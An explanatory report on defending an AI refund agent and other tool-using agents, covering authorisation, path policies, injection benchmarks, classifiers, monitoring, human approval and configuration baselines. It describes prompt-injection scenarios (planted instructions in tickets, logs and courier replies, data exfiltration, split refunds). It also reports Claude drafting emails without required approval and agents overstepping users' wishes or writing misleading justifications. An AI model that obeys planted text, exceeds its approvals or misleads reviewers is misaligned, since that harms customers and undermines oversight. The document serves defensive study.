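| Policy decision point | The order, card and amount fit the rule: allow | $38 to another card (deny) or $80 to the right card (hold) |
| Daily budget | The day's total goes from $1,240 to $1,278, under the $2,000 cap | A refund that would take the total past $2,000 |
| Network | The payments company is on the payment tool's list, so the connection opens | Sending data to an unknown server |
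| Payments tool | The company finds the original purchase and pays the card | A refund for a purchase that doesn't exist |

### The confused deputy and stale authorisation

An agent can pass an identity check and still be working for the wrong person. In the confused deputy problem, which the computer scientist Norm Hardy named in 1988, someone who lacks the authority to do something gets a program with that authority to do it for them. The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies illustrates the problem with a hypothetical procurement agent. An organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it deploys the agent. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses carefully worded requests to make the agent modify contracts and approve payments.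 No alert goes off, because the logs show a trusted agent using its own access.

Giving the agent a separate identity doesn't stop people from using it to do things they aren't allowed to do themselves. Podala Narasimha recommends a token that identifies both the agent and the person it is working for, so that a tool permits only what both are allowed to do. If a warehouse worker asked the procurement agent to approve an invoice, the tool would reject the request because the worker isn't allowed to approve invoices.

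This works less well for the refund agent. A joint token suits the order database because customers are entitled to see their own orders. But they aren't entitled to issue refunds, so a refund tool that required the customer's authority could never issue one. The retailer has to decide in advance, as in the sample rule, when a customer's request justifies using the agent's authority. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, make the related point that a customer service agent works for many people with conflicting goals, so no single customer's wishes should determine its permissions.

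Authorisation becomes stale when a system keeps relying on a permission it checked earlier. In a hypothetical support-ticket scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, decisions cached at start-up let an attacker who had taken over one component reach sensitive account functions. Suppose the system stored its "allow" decision at 9:00, the attacker took over the component at 11:00 and security staff withdrew the permission at 11:05. The stored decision would still let the attacker in at noon.

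Checking with the decision point on every call would close that gap from 11:05. In the first five minutes, it would help only if the attacker asked for something outside the rules, because a fresh check would otherwise give the same answer as the stored one. Speed is a weak reason for storing decisions if *aiAuthZ*'s figure is typical, although a gateway on another machine also adds some network delay.

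### Rules about sequences of actions

Two permitted actions can do harm together. Suppose the refund agent can email couriers about missing parcels and read customers' purchase histories to spot fraudulent claims. An instruction planted in a courier's reply could get the agent to read a customer's history and email it to the courier. A check on each separate call would allow both, because the agent reads histories and emails couriers every day.

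Podala Narasimha draws on the programmer Simon Willison's rule of thumb against combining untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send information out. An attacker can achieve less if any one of these is missing. The refund agent needs all three, so the retailer has to control the order in which the agent uses them.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, define such a rule formally. Each policy *j* is a function that gives the same output whenever it receives the same inputs:

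```
π_j(A, P_i, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]
```

*A* is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose. *P_i* is the path so far, or the steps the agent has completed. *s\** is the action it proposes to take next, and Σ is a record of relevant facts shared across all the organisation's agents. The output is the probability that the action would violate the policy, and for most practical rules it is 0 or 1. An ordinary tool list is a special case that depends only on the agent and the type of action. An instruction in the prompt isn't a policy in this sense, because it changes what the agent is likely to propose without evaluating the proposal.

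For the refund agent, *A* is refund-agent and *s\** is an email to a courier. If *P_i* contains only the ticket and the delivery record, the policy returns 0 and the email goes out. If *P_i* also contains a customer's purchase history, the policy returns 1 and the gateway blocks the email. The rule is crude, since it would also block a harmless "where is parcel 4417?" once the agent had opened the history. Kaptein and colleagues offer a graduated version, which divides the highest sensitivity rating of any data read so far by the maximum on the scale. If purchase histories rate 3 out of 4, the email scores 0.75, and the retailer has to decide whether that is high enough to block it.

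The same method catches the $80 claim that the agent tries to pay as two $40 refunds. The policy adds each proposed refund to those already paid on the order. The first brings the total to $40, which is allowed, but the second would bring it to $80, which exceeds the $50 cap. If the customer opens a new ticket the next day, the path starts empty, so the running total has to be in Σ.

A shared record can fail when two copies of the agent handle two tickets about the same order at the same moment. Both could read a refund total of zero, and both could pay. Kyvvu, a company with which Kaptein and Khan are affiliated, sells an engine of this kind that updates its shared record with a short delay. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that the engine may miss violations when many agents run at once. For refunds, it would be simpler and safer for the payments tool to keep the total for each order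 and update it in the same step as the payment.

Combining policies can also block actions that no single policy would block. The engine calculates the probability that an action violates at least one policy as 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…, with one factor for each policy's score. If ten policies each return 0.05, the combined score is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40. A retailer that stopped every action above 0.3 would block this one. The formula treats the policies as independent, which similar policies won't be. Nobody has yet calibrated the scores against real violations, so they aren't true probabilities either. Kaptein and colleagues therefore advise running a new policy in a mode that only records its decisions before letting it block anything.

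The engine is also a single point of failure. If it goes down, the retailer must either stop all refunds or pay them unchecked, and Kaptein and colleagues accept only the first option where regulators require guarantees. The audit log must also be secured because it contains the data that the policies are supposed to protect. If an agent writes a script that reads the database and sends the email, the engine may treat those two steps as one. The paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how often path policies would catch real leaks or how much legitimate work they would block.

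### A worked architecture

Podala Narasimha shows how to combine these controls on Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running software across many machines, using the example of an agent that helps run a company's computer systems. The design assumes that an attacker already controls the agent. It has seven layers: identity, authorisation, isolated execution, network limits, a gateway for tools, protection of data and secrets, and detection at runtime.

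In one of the walkthroughs, an online shop's checkout program is producing errors, and an attacker has planted an instruction in the logs to shut the checkout down. One agent reads the logs but can't change anything, and it passes a summary to a second agent, which plans the repair. If the second agent still follows the planted instruction, the gateway refuses the command because its rules forbid reducing any program to zero running copies. If someone has misconfigured the gateway, the Kubernetes control server is supposed to apply a similar rule of its own. Repeated refusals also raise an alert. A legitimate restart goes through the same gateway, which waits for an engineer to approve that exact command.

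How much work this takes depends on the cloud provider. In October 2026, Google's and Microsoft's Kubernetes services both offered managed sandboxes and let customers limit network access by hostname. Amazon's offered neither, so its customers would have to install the sandbox software themselves and keep it patched.

The paper gives no measured attack-success rates, delays or costs, and it presents its table of threats and defences as the author's own assessment. It proposes useful experiments, such as switching off the upper layers to test whether the next layer down stops the attack alone. An operator could run the same test after a change, because a lower layer may have failed unnoticed while the layers above it stopped every attack.

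### Permissions in research and in products

The permission systems researchers have proposed for agents are quite different from those in the products people use. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 papers and systems that let individual users influence what an agent can do. They found three common aims: little work for the user (12 systems), rules with a formal basis (11) and deterministic enforcement (12). None fully achieved all three, and none had mathematically proved that its enforcement software applies the rules correctly. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

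Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. The agents mostly either asked the user about one action after another or let an AI reviewer decide, with little explanation. Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking, even though the user had set that action to "Needs approval". Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. In ChatGPT's agent mode, they found no way to set permissions for the remote browser. The commercial agents were better than the research systems at letting users revise permissions over time, though a Claude Cowork session kept its access to files if the user reopened it.

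Part of the gap probably exists because exact rules take effort to write, and companies that make products for the general public can't expect users to specify arguments and data flows. A business that runs its own agent can pay someone to do this. The survey covers permissions that individual users set, so it is less informative about what a retailer could enforce through its own gateway. It does show that operators can't rely on a setting's label to know what the setting does.

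### How well the limits hold

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports the closest test to the refund agent. Between March and August 2026, a public contest offered $6,500 in prizes to people who could talk an AI payment agent into breaking its rules. Uchibeke replayed 4,371 of the contestants' attempts against 14 models in a simulated bank, with and without a deterministic check between the model and the payment tool. At the three levels where the rules allowed payments only to some recipients, the models alone made 140 forbidden transfers in 76,842 trials, or about 1 in 550. With the check, they made none in 69,297 trials.

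The check let 25,370 payments through, so it didn't get this result by refusing everything. Although the observed rate was zero, the true rate could be as high as 0.38% of attack sessions, at 95% confidence. Uchibeke, whose company APort developed the check, limits the claim to correctly configured rules. At the strictest of the three levels, the tested version also required a confirmation code that APort's published rules don't enforce, so the result at that level doesn't apply to those rules.

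Aljumaily and colleagues tested more kinds of action, but only with two small open models, which are much weaker than the commercial models a retailer would rent. Against the larger model with no defences, attackers achieved their goal in 86% of trials. A list of permitted tools reduced this to 67%, and the strictest rules reduced it to 8%, even though the model still proposed the attacker's action in 84% of trials. The strictest rules also helped the smaller model with ordinary work by blocking its own mistakes. It completed 71% of its tasks with them and 50% without them.

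The simple and careful argument checks performed about equally well in these trials, which used fixed attacks that didn't vary the arguments. They differed only against the 33 variants. A retailer that replayed the same few attacks after every change could easily mistake a weak check for a strong one.

Testing the rules without the model avoids some of these problems. *Sapien* (2026) assumes that an attacker already controls the agent and looks for any permitted sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. Some goals are certain to be impossible because the rules forbid a tool that the attack needs. For other goals, an AI model searches for a sequence that works. Any sequence it finds reveals a flaw in the rules that the retailer needs to fix, whichever model its agent uses. If it finds none, a more capable model might still find one later.

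### Permitted harm and badly written rules

A customer whose parcel arrived can say that it didn't, and the sample rule will allow the $38 refund because the order, card and amount are all correct. The retailer could require the courier's record to show the parcel as lost. That would stop some of these claims, but it would also deny refunds to honest customers whose parcels were stolen from the doorstep.

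The same problem occurred in the experiments. In Aljumaily and colleagues' trials, every attack that got past the strictest rules involved one task, in which the agent had permission to write a status report and wrote a false one. This attack worked in all 12 attempts with the larger model. Stricter checks on the arguments wouldn't have helped, because the file and tool were correct and only the content was wrong. In Uchibeke's test, most of the payments that went through went to an approved recipient, in conversations where people were trying to cheat the agent. Uchibeke doesn't judge whether those payments were legitimate, and the check couldn't determine this.

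A compromised model can do more harm when rules are missing. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a fully compromised model and rated the severity of the worst action it achieved from 0 to 10. The average was 0.69 with every rule in place, 1.62 when each rule had a one in five chance of being absent, and 10 with no rules. The exact figures depend on the severity scale, but enforcing the existing rules reliably does not make up for a missing one.

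A rule can also be in place but cover the wrong accounts. In Podala Narasimha's architecture, the sample rule for the Kubernetes control server covers only accounts in the agents' section of the system. The tools that carry out the agents' commands have separate accounts in another section, so the rule as printed wouldn't catch the shutdown command it is supposed to stop in the walkthrough. The paper presents its samples as illustrations and elsewhere calls for rules that cover the tools' accounts too, so the fix is short. But the control server would enforce the printed rule as written, and its logs would show no errors.

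## Trained behaviour, filters, monitoring and human approval

A rule at the payments tool can check the order, the card and the amount, but not whether a customer is lying about a missing parcel. For questions like that, operators rely on controls that involve judgement: the model's training, classifiers that screen what the agent reads and does, monitoring of the agent's logs, and people who approve its actions. All four are probabilistic, so an operator needs to know how often each one fails. Published failure rates vary greatly because both the controls and the tests differ.

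### Training a model to resist and to ask

The harness labels each piece of context with a role, such as the operator's instructions or the user's message. AI companies train models to follow the higher-ranking role when two pieces conflict. Researchers call this ranking an instruction hierarchy. If a ticket tells the refund agent to pay a stranger's card, a well-trained model treats the instruction as part of the ticket's content and doesn't obey it.

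*Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a submission to NIST from the AI search company Perplexity, explains why the hierarchy is not a guarantee. Role labels are part of the same text sequence as everything else the model reads, and nothing in the model's architecture stops it from acting on a low-ranking passage. Following the hierarchy is only a learned convention, and it competes with models' tendency to give extra weight to recent text and with training that rewards them for complying with the latest request. Most tests of the hierarchy use trivial conflicts, such as whether to answer in capital letters, so a model could pass those tests and still obey a planted instruction to move money.

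Developers also run automated attack tools against an agent, collect the injections that work and retrain the model to resist them. A larger collection doesn't necessarily make the model more resistant. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers ran two attack tools against the same small model on 560 practice tasks. One tool succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while the other succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers retrained a separate copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three new attacks. In the worst case, the attack succeeded in 19 of 40 tasks against the copy trained on the larger collection and in 11 of 40 against the other.

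Forty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers picked tasks that simple attacks had already broken. But the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of their four setups. They think the tools kept rewording a few techniques, so the model learned to resist those and little else. If a provider advertises thousands of blocked attacks, the retailer should ask how many different techniques those attacks used.

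The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check that each action serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who kept rewriting their injections over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks.

Training can also teach a model to ask when it isn't sure what the user wants. One question could have prevented the email agent's mass deletion. Anthropic told NIST that Claude asks for clarification on 16.4% of turns in the most complex tasks, more than twice the rate in the simplest ones. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops. The figure comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of 500,000 interactive sessions of Claude Code, its programming agent. As tasks got harder,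 Claude's questions increased faster than users' interruptions.

The figure measures how often Claude asks, not whether it asks at the right time. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may be unnecessary, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before changing any files, may affect the count. Claude classified the sessions, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the underlying data by hand. In a related sample of Claude's stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, but clarified a vague request in only 13% and sought approval for an action in only 11%. The data come from one product, used overwhelmingly for programming, in late 2025 and early 2026.

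A refund agent might ask more or less often than that. The person available to answer its questions is also often the customer, who wants the refund, a problem that a programming agent usually doesn't have.

### How robustness depends on the test

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released in January 2025, shows how much a test result can depend on the attacks used. CAISI's staff tested an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a public test bed with simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tools. The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time. The staff then worked with specialists from the UK AI Security Institute to write attacks aimed at this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others they held back. The strongest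 new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

Both figures are for the same model, so the increase came from better attacks and not from a weaker agent. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need to know much about the target system.

CAISI also found that the average success rate across five malicious tasks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost certainly have worked. The average reached only 80% because the agent resisted some tasks far better than others. Operators therefore need separate results for each kind of harm. An average counts sending a stranger a harmless email and running a malicious program equally, although the second could give an attacker control of the user's computer.

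*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored the competition, and CAISI helped with the analysis. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, the attack had to make an assistant sorting email mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

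Every model failed at least once. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the lowest rate, and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest. More capable models weren't reliably more robust. Successful attacks rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest, so participants weren't running out of attacks that worked.

Contestants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they needed to trigger, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper limit on the success rate of single-turn attacks. The contestants' extra information supports that reading, but the rates average over experts and beginners, so a persistent expert could do better than 8.5%. The models also date from 2025, and the organisers turned off extended reasoning for most of them.

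Newer results show an even wider gap between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes safety results for each model and keeps the test items private so they stay out of training data. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

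These percentages aren't comparable with the competition's, because the tracker allows 15 attacks and the competition counted each attempt separately. If attempts were independent, a model that failed on 0.5% of attempts would fail at least once in 15 attempts about 7% of the time (1 − 0.995¹⁵), and one that failed on 8.5% would do so about 74% of the time. CAISI's repeated attempts show that independence is a poor assumption, so these are only rough conversions. A rate over many attempts is more useful to the retailer, because an attacker can open more than one ticket.

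### Filters on inputs and actions

A classifier is a model that sorts items into categories, such as "suspicious" and "not suspicious". An operator can use one to check the agent's inputs for planted instructions and another to check its proposed actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that does both. Auto mode replaces most of the approval prompts programmers would otherwise have to answer.

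The input classifier scans files, web pages and other tool results before they reach the agent. If something looks like an attempt to redirect the agent, the classifier adds a warning and passes the text on, because the agent may need it. In the experiment that Help Net Security reported, a filter called PromptGuard discarded everything it flagged. Under one attack it blocked slightly more than PIPETTE did, but the agent finished the user's real task only 16% of the time. A retailer that discarded every suspicious ticket would leave some honest customers without a reply.

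The action classifier then decides whether the user authorised each riskier action. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, because a misguided agent could write a persuasive justification. It doesn't receive tool results either, so text planted in a web page can't reach it directly. But this means it can't always determine where a value came from. If the agent cancels job 123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that number in a search or made it up.

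This design depends on the user being trustworthy. A programmer working on their own project usually is, but the refund agent's user is the customer. If a retailer copied the design unchanged, its classifier would check whether the customer had authorised the refund. The classifier should instead compare the action with the retailer's instructions and treat the ticket as a claim that might be false.

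The action classifier works in two stages to save time and reduce false alarms. A quick check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower check reviews whatever the first one flags. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the quick check alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, compared with 0.4% for the two together. However, adding the second stage also let through a larger share of dangerous actions. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true two-stage rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%.

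In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to the action. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as approval of the new one.

Changes that improve a classifier overall can also make it miss attacks it used to catch. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes tests of its classifier by Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation. Apollo shared some of its successful attacks with Anthropic, then retested the classifier after Anthropic had changed it. Among attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the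 old version had caught. An operator that retested only the earlier misses would not have found these regressions.

Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against prompt injection. The testers ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models using auto mode. But the same models without safeguards failed only 0.09% of the time on average, or about two failures in 2,160 attempts. The test is therefore good evidence that the models themselves resist these attacks, but it provides almost no evidence of how much the classifiers added. The testers had also optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, so the results don't show how the newer models would do against attacks written for them.

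OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was more vulnerable in the same test. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time when it ran with full access and 5.8% of the time when OpenAI's automatic reviewer checked its actions. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.

### Monitoring and the arithmetic of alarms

A classifier that blocks actions has to decide immediately. A monitor can take longer and analyse many actions together, so it can detect patterns such as six refunds to one household in a month, each within the rules. But some of the money has usually been paid out by the time anyone looks.

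Monitors also raise false alarms, and because harmful actions are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber real ones. Suppose a large retailer's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor that detects 95% of harmful actions and flags 1% of harmless ones would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day and nine or ten correct ones.

- Real alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False alarms: 99,990 × 0.01 = about 1,000
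- Total: about 1,010, of which 0.9% are real

At 30 seconds per alarm, a reviewer needs about 8 hours and 25 minutes to check the day's alarms. The reviewer sees more than 100 false alarms for every real one, and the monitor still misses a harmful action every two days on average. Expecting most alarms to be real because of the 95% figure is known as the base-rate fallacy. Li and colleagues warn that agents make the problem worse because they read so much harmless text.

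Reducing false alarms helps far more here than improving detection. Perfect detection would add half a real alarm a day and leave the reviewer's workload almost unchanged. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 110 alarms, 9% of them real, which would take 55 minutes to review. Auto mode's 0.4% false-alarm rate and 17% miss rate, if they held for this retailer, would give about 408 alarms, 2% of them real. The retailer can also put the largest refunds first in the queue and group alarms that share a cause, so that one badly worded rule doesn't lead to 300 separate reviews.

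A monitor's inputs matter as much as its error rates. Successful attacks in the Gray Swan competition usually left no trace in the agent's final reply, so a monitor that read only the emails to customers would miss most of them. The record of tool calls would show the harmful action, but Dziemian and colleagues point out that these records are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. In practice, software has to read them first and pass a small number to a person.

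Some developers also monitor a model's written reasoning, which can reveal a bad intention behind an innocent-looking action. Operators often can't do this because providers typically don't expose the raw reasoning. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adds that an agent's displayed reasoning is useful only if it matches what the model is doing.

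Monitoring achieves little unless someone can act on what it finds. Feng and colleagues examined 22 agent systems and distinguished interrupting an agent from taking over its work. Supervisors need a plan for actions already in progress in either case. If a supervisor stops the refund agent after it has paid a customer but before it has recorded the refund, the next person to open the ticket may pay the customer again.

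### Approving actions, plans and exceptions

Under per-action approval, a person approves or rejects each action before the agent takes it. This gives the reviewer the most control but also the most work. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of approval prompts. This rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because careful reviewers would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were safe.

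To test how closely people pay attention to approval prompts, a research company had 1,053 paid testers do programming work with Claude Code and replaced the text of one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after they had answered 50 prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

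The decline over a session is good evidence of consent fatigue, in which people who see too many requests stop reading them. The 13.6% figure is harder to apply elsewhere, because the testers had little to lose when working on projects that weren't their own, and because Anthropic was promoting a product that removes the prompts. Staff whose job is to judge refund claims would probably do better than programmers who see each prompt as an interruption. The retailer can use the same method to find out, by adding occasional invented claims to the queue, making sure that approving them pays nobody, and counting how often staff refuse them.

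Under plan approval, the agent describes what it intends to do, and a person must approve the whole plan before the agent starts. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely than individual prompts, though they may reject many for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the proposed design. Anthropic told NIST that plan review works only if plans are short enough to read.

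The agent also proposes its plan before it has read everything that could affect its actions. If the refund agent proposes to "check 40 delayed orders and refund the lost ones", nobody knows what the courier's replies will contain. The approval should therefore set limits that the gateway can enforce, such as allowing refunds only for these 40 orders, only to the original cards, and up to $1,500 in total. Without such limits, an instruction planted in a courier's reply could change what the agent does after the manager has approved the plan.

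Approval by exception sends only selected actions to a person. The retailer's $50 threshold and auto mode both work this way. Auto mode normally lets Claude look for a safer route after a block, but it prompts the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Li and colleagues suggest letting users set a risk level above which the agent must ask, and giving them periodic summaries of everything it did below that level. Reviewers can't catch mistakes in actions they never see, so the retailer should also have staff review a random sample of refunds that went through automatically.

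### What an approval should cover

Suppose a member of staff approves an $80 refund on order 5120. If the system records only "refund approved", the agent could use that approval for a different amount, card or order. The approval should instead name the exact arguments of the call:

```
action:       issue_refund
order:        5120
amount:       80.00 USD
destination:  card that paid for order 5120
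approved by:  staff member 27
valid until:  14:30 today
uses left:    1
```

The gateway holds the agent's request, shows these values to the reviewer and stores the decision. Before making the payment, it compares the call with the stored record. If any value differs, or the approval has expired, the agent needs a new approval. This fixed comparison prevents an approval from being treated as covering more than it did, which caused most of the auto mode misses that were examined.

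Approvals need to expire because circumstances change. An approval given at 14:00 is based on what the reviewer knew then. The courier might find the parcel at 15:00, or a colleague might refund the customer by phone. Limiting each approval to one use also stops the agent from paying twice if it retries after an error.

The reviewer should see the values that the gateway will act on, not a summary by the agent. Dziemian and colleagues warn that a compromised model may invent a plausible explanation for a harmful action, and Feng and colleagues warn that an agent might subtly nudge people towards approving. If the screen shows only "routine refund for a delayed parcel", the reviewer may approve it quickly without seeing an unfamiliar card number that would have given them a reason to stop.

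Exact approvals create more prompts, and people who are tired of prompts write broad standing permissions. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command line had created a rule approving some commands in advance. Many of the rules covered general-purpose programming tools, which can do almost anything. Auto mode ignores such rules while it is running. A retailer could reduce prompts more safely by approving a narrow range, such as a refund of up to $85 on order 5120 in case the shipping charge changes, instead of all refunds up to $85.

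### Whether a person should always be involved

US officials disagreed about whether a human must always be in the loop at a Washington conference on October 21, 2026, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk (2026). Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said a human must. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Agriculture Department, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step after staff cutbacks and with limited contract support. Rojas preferred to let the tools work and report back, under restricted privileges and continuous monitoring.

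Constant human involvement is most justified where a mistake would be serious and the agent lacks context. A customs officer may know something about a case that isn't in any file, and someone has to be accountable for the decision. Even Anthropic, which wants most users to stop approving individual actions, recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

The main argument against human approval is the workload. Spending 30 seconds on each of the 100,000 daily actions in the alarm example would take 833 hours a day, or more than 100 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. The study of paid testers suggests that many reviewers would become inattentive long before their shifts ended.

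Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require approval of every action, and should ask whether people can monitor an agent effectively and step in. New Claude Code users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent, not a loss of oversight. That is plausible for programming, where people can test the results and undo most mistakes. The interpretation is less convincing for refunds and customer emails, which are hard to take back. The higher interruption rate also doesn't show that users interrupted at the right moments.

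Feng and colleagues are more willing to regulate the interface. They want rules to protect features such as interruption and user-defined approval conditions, because developers might otherwise remove them for convenience or under market pressure. But they acknowledge that requiring people to watch an agent doesn't guarantee that they pay attention, and they compare inattentive users to drivers of partly automated cars who keep their hands on the wheel but stop concentrating.

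The two officials may disagree less than they seem to, because "in the loop" can mean approving every step or being responsible for the result. One way to satisfy both is to require approval only for actions that nobody can undo. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by Anthropic's business customers, Claude judged only 0.8% irreversible. At that rate, 100,000 actions would include 800 that needed approval, which would take under seven hours at 30 seconds each. The retailer's share would be much higher because its agent mostly pays refunds and sends emails, so the retailer would also need a threshold such as the $50 limit.

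### Why miss rates don't simply multiply

Operators combine these controls in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If a filter misses 10% of attacks and a reviewer misses 10%, it is tempting to multiply the two and expect 1% to get past both. That works only if the errors are independent, meaning that the reviewer is just as good at catching the attacks that the filter missed as at catching the rest. The correct calculation is:

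```
combined miss rate = (filter's miss rate)
                     × (reviewer's miss rate on what the filter missed)
```

If the reviewer misses half of the attacks that get past the filter, the combined miss rate is 0.10 × 0.50 = 5%, five times the expected 1%. If the reviewer misses all of them, the rate is 10%, the same as with the filter alone.

The experiment with paid testers shows this kind of overlap. Anthropic published the totals and the number of commands that only one side caught, and the other figures can be found by subtraction.

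| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, probably because some dangerous commands look more ordinary than others. The classifier alone missed 11.0% of the commands. Requiring approval from both would still have let 10.4% through, compared with 9.5% if their errors had been independent. However, the testers judged every command without help, and someone who knew that a classifier had already cleared a command might look at it even less carefully.

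Layers can make the same errors if they run on similar models, read the same misleading text or rely on the same incorrect record. Attacks in the Gray Swan competition often worked on more than one model, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that those developed against robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones. If a retailer used a cheap, less robust model to check a stronger agent, an attack that worked on the agent might therefore work on the checker too. Attackers can also search for shared errors by rewriting a ticket until it gets past every layer.

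Layers are less likely to miss the same cases if they receive different information. Auto mode's action classifier can't read the web page that misled the agent, so the page has to fool the agent into proposing an action that also looks legitimate to the classifier. A fixed refund cap is even less exposed, because persuasive text has no effect on it. An error in the order database could still mislead the agent, the staff and the gateway at once. To estimate how much gets past all of its controls, the retailer has to run the same bad cases through every layer and count the ones that no layer stops.

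## Recording an agent's configuration and sorting changes by risk

A count of the bad cases that get past every control applies to only one version of the agent. If the retailer rewrites an instruction, the count may no longer be accurate. The retailer therefore needs a configuration baseline, the approved record of every component and setting that shapes the agent's behaviour. It also needs a way to decide how much checking each change from that baseline requires.

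### What the baseline lists

Software teams already version their code, but code is only a small part of what determines an agent's behaviour. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) proposes a "release manifest" that lists everything the operator deploys together, including prompts, model identifiers, tool definitions and test scores. Guidance from Amazon Web Services, *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities*, adds tool permissions and the thresholds at which the agent hands a case to a person.

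A short baseline for the refund agent might look like this, with invented values:

```
REFUND-AGENT BASELINE 14      approved 3 November, head of support

model         provider's fixed version 2026-08, reasoning effort "high"
instructions  version 31, hash 9c41e7
harness       version 5.2
tools         read_order 2.0      track_parcel 1.7 (hosted)
              issue_refund 3.1    send_email 1.4
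              hash of all tool descriptions: 77b0d2
permissions   read one order per ticket, with a 5-minute token
              refund only to the card that paid
limits        50.00 USD per order without approval, 2,000 USD a day
memory        notes on past contacts only, deleted after 90 days
              no note may change a limit or an instruction
filter        ticket filter 2.3, flags scores above 0.80
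approvals     staff decide refunds above 50.00 USD, about 30 a day
network       tool gateway and model provider only
tests         planted instructions obeyed: 6 of 400
              forbidden refunds paid: 0 of 400
              ordinary tickets handled correctly: 388 of 400
```

A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and changing a single comma produces a different code. The baseline includes a hash of the tool descriptions because the model reads them when it chooses a tool, so a supplier that rewrites a description can change the agent's behaviour without changing the tool itself. The baseline also lists what each credential allows, but never contains the secret keys.

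Model settings need their own entry in the baseline. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium to reduce delays, and users began reporting that the product seemed less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the company reversed the change about five weeks later. A baseline that listed only the model's name would have been the same before and after the change.

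The baseline includes the test results because they apply only to that combination of parts. It also includes the rate of 30 approvals a day because the quality of staff review depends on the workload.

AWS distinguishes the baseline from the previous version. The previous version may have been live for only an hour before someone replaced it, so nobody knows yet whether it was any good. The team should explicitly designate a known-good version as the baseline and return to it if something goes wrong.

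### How each kind of change comes to light

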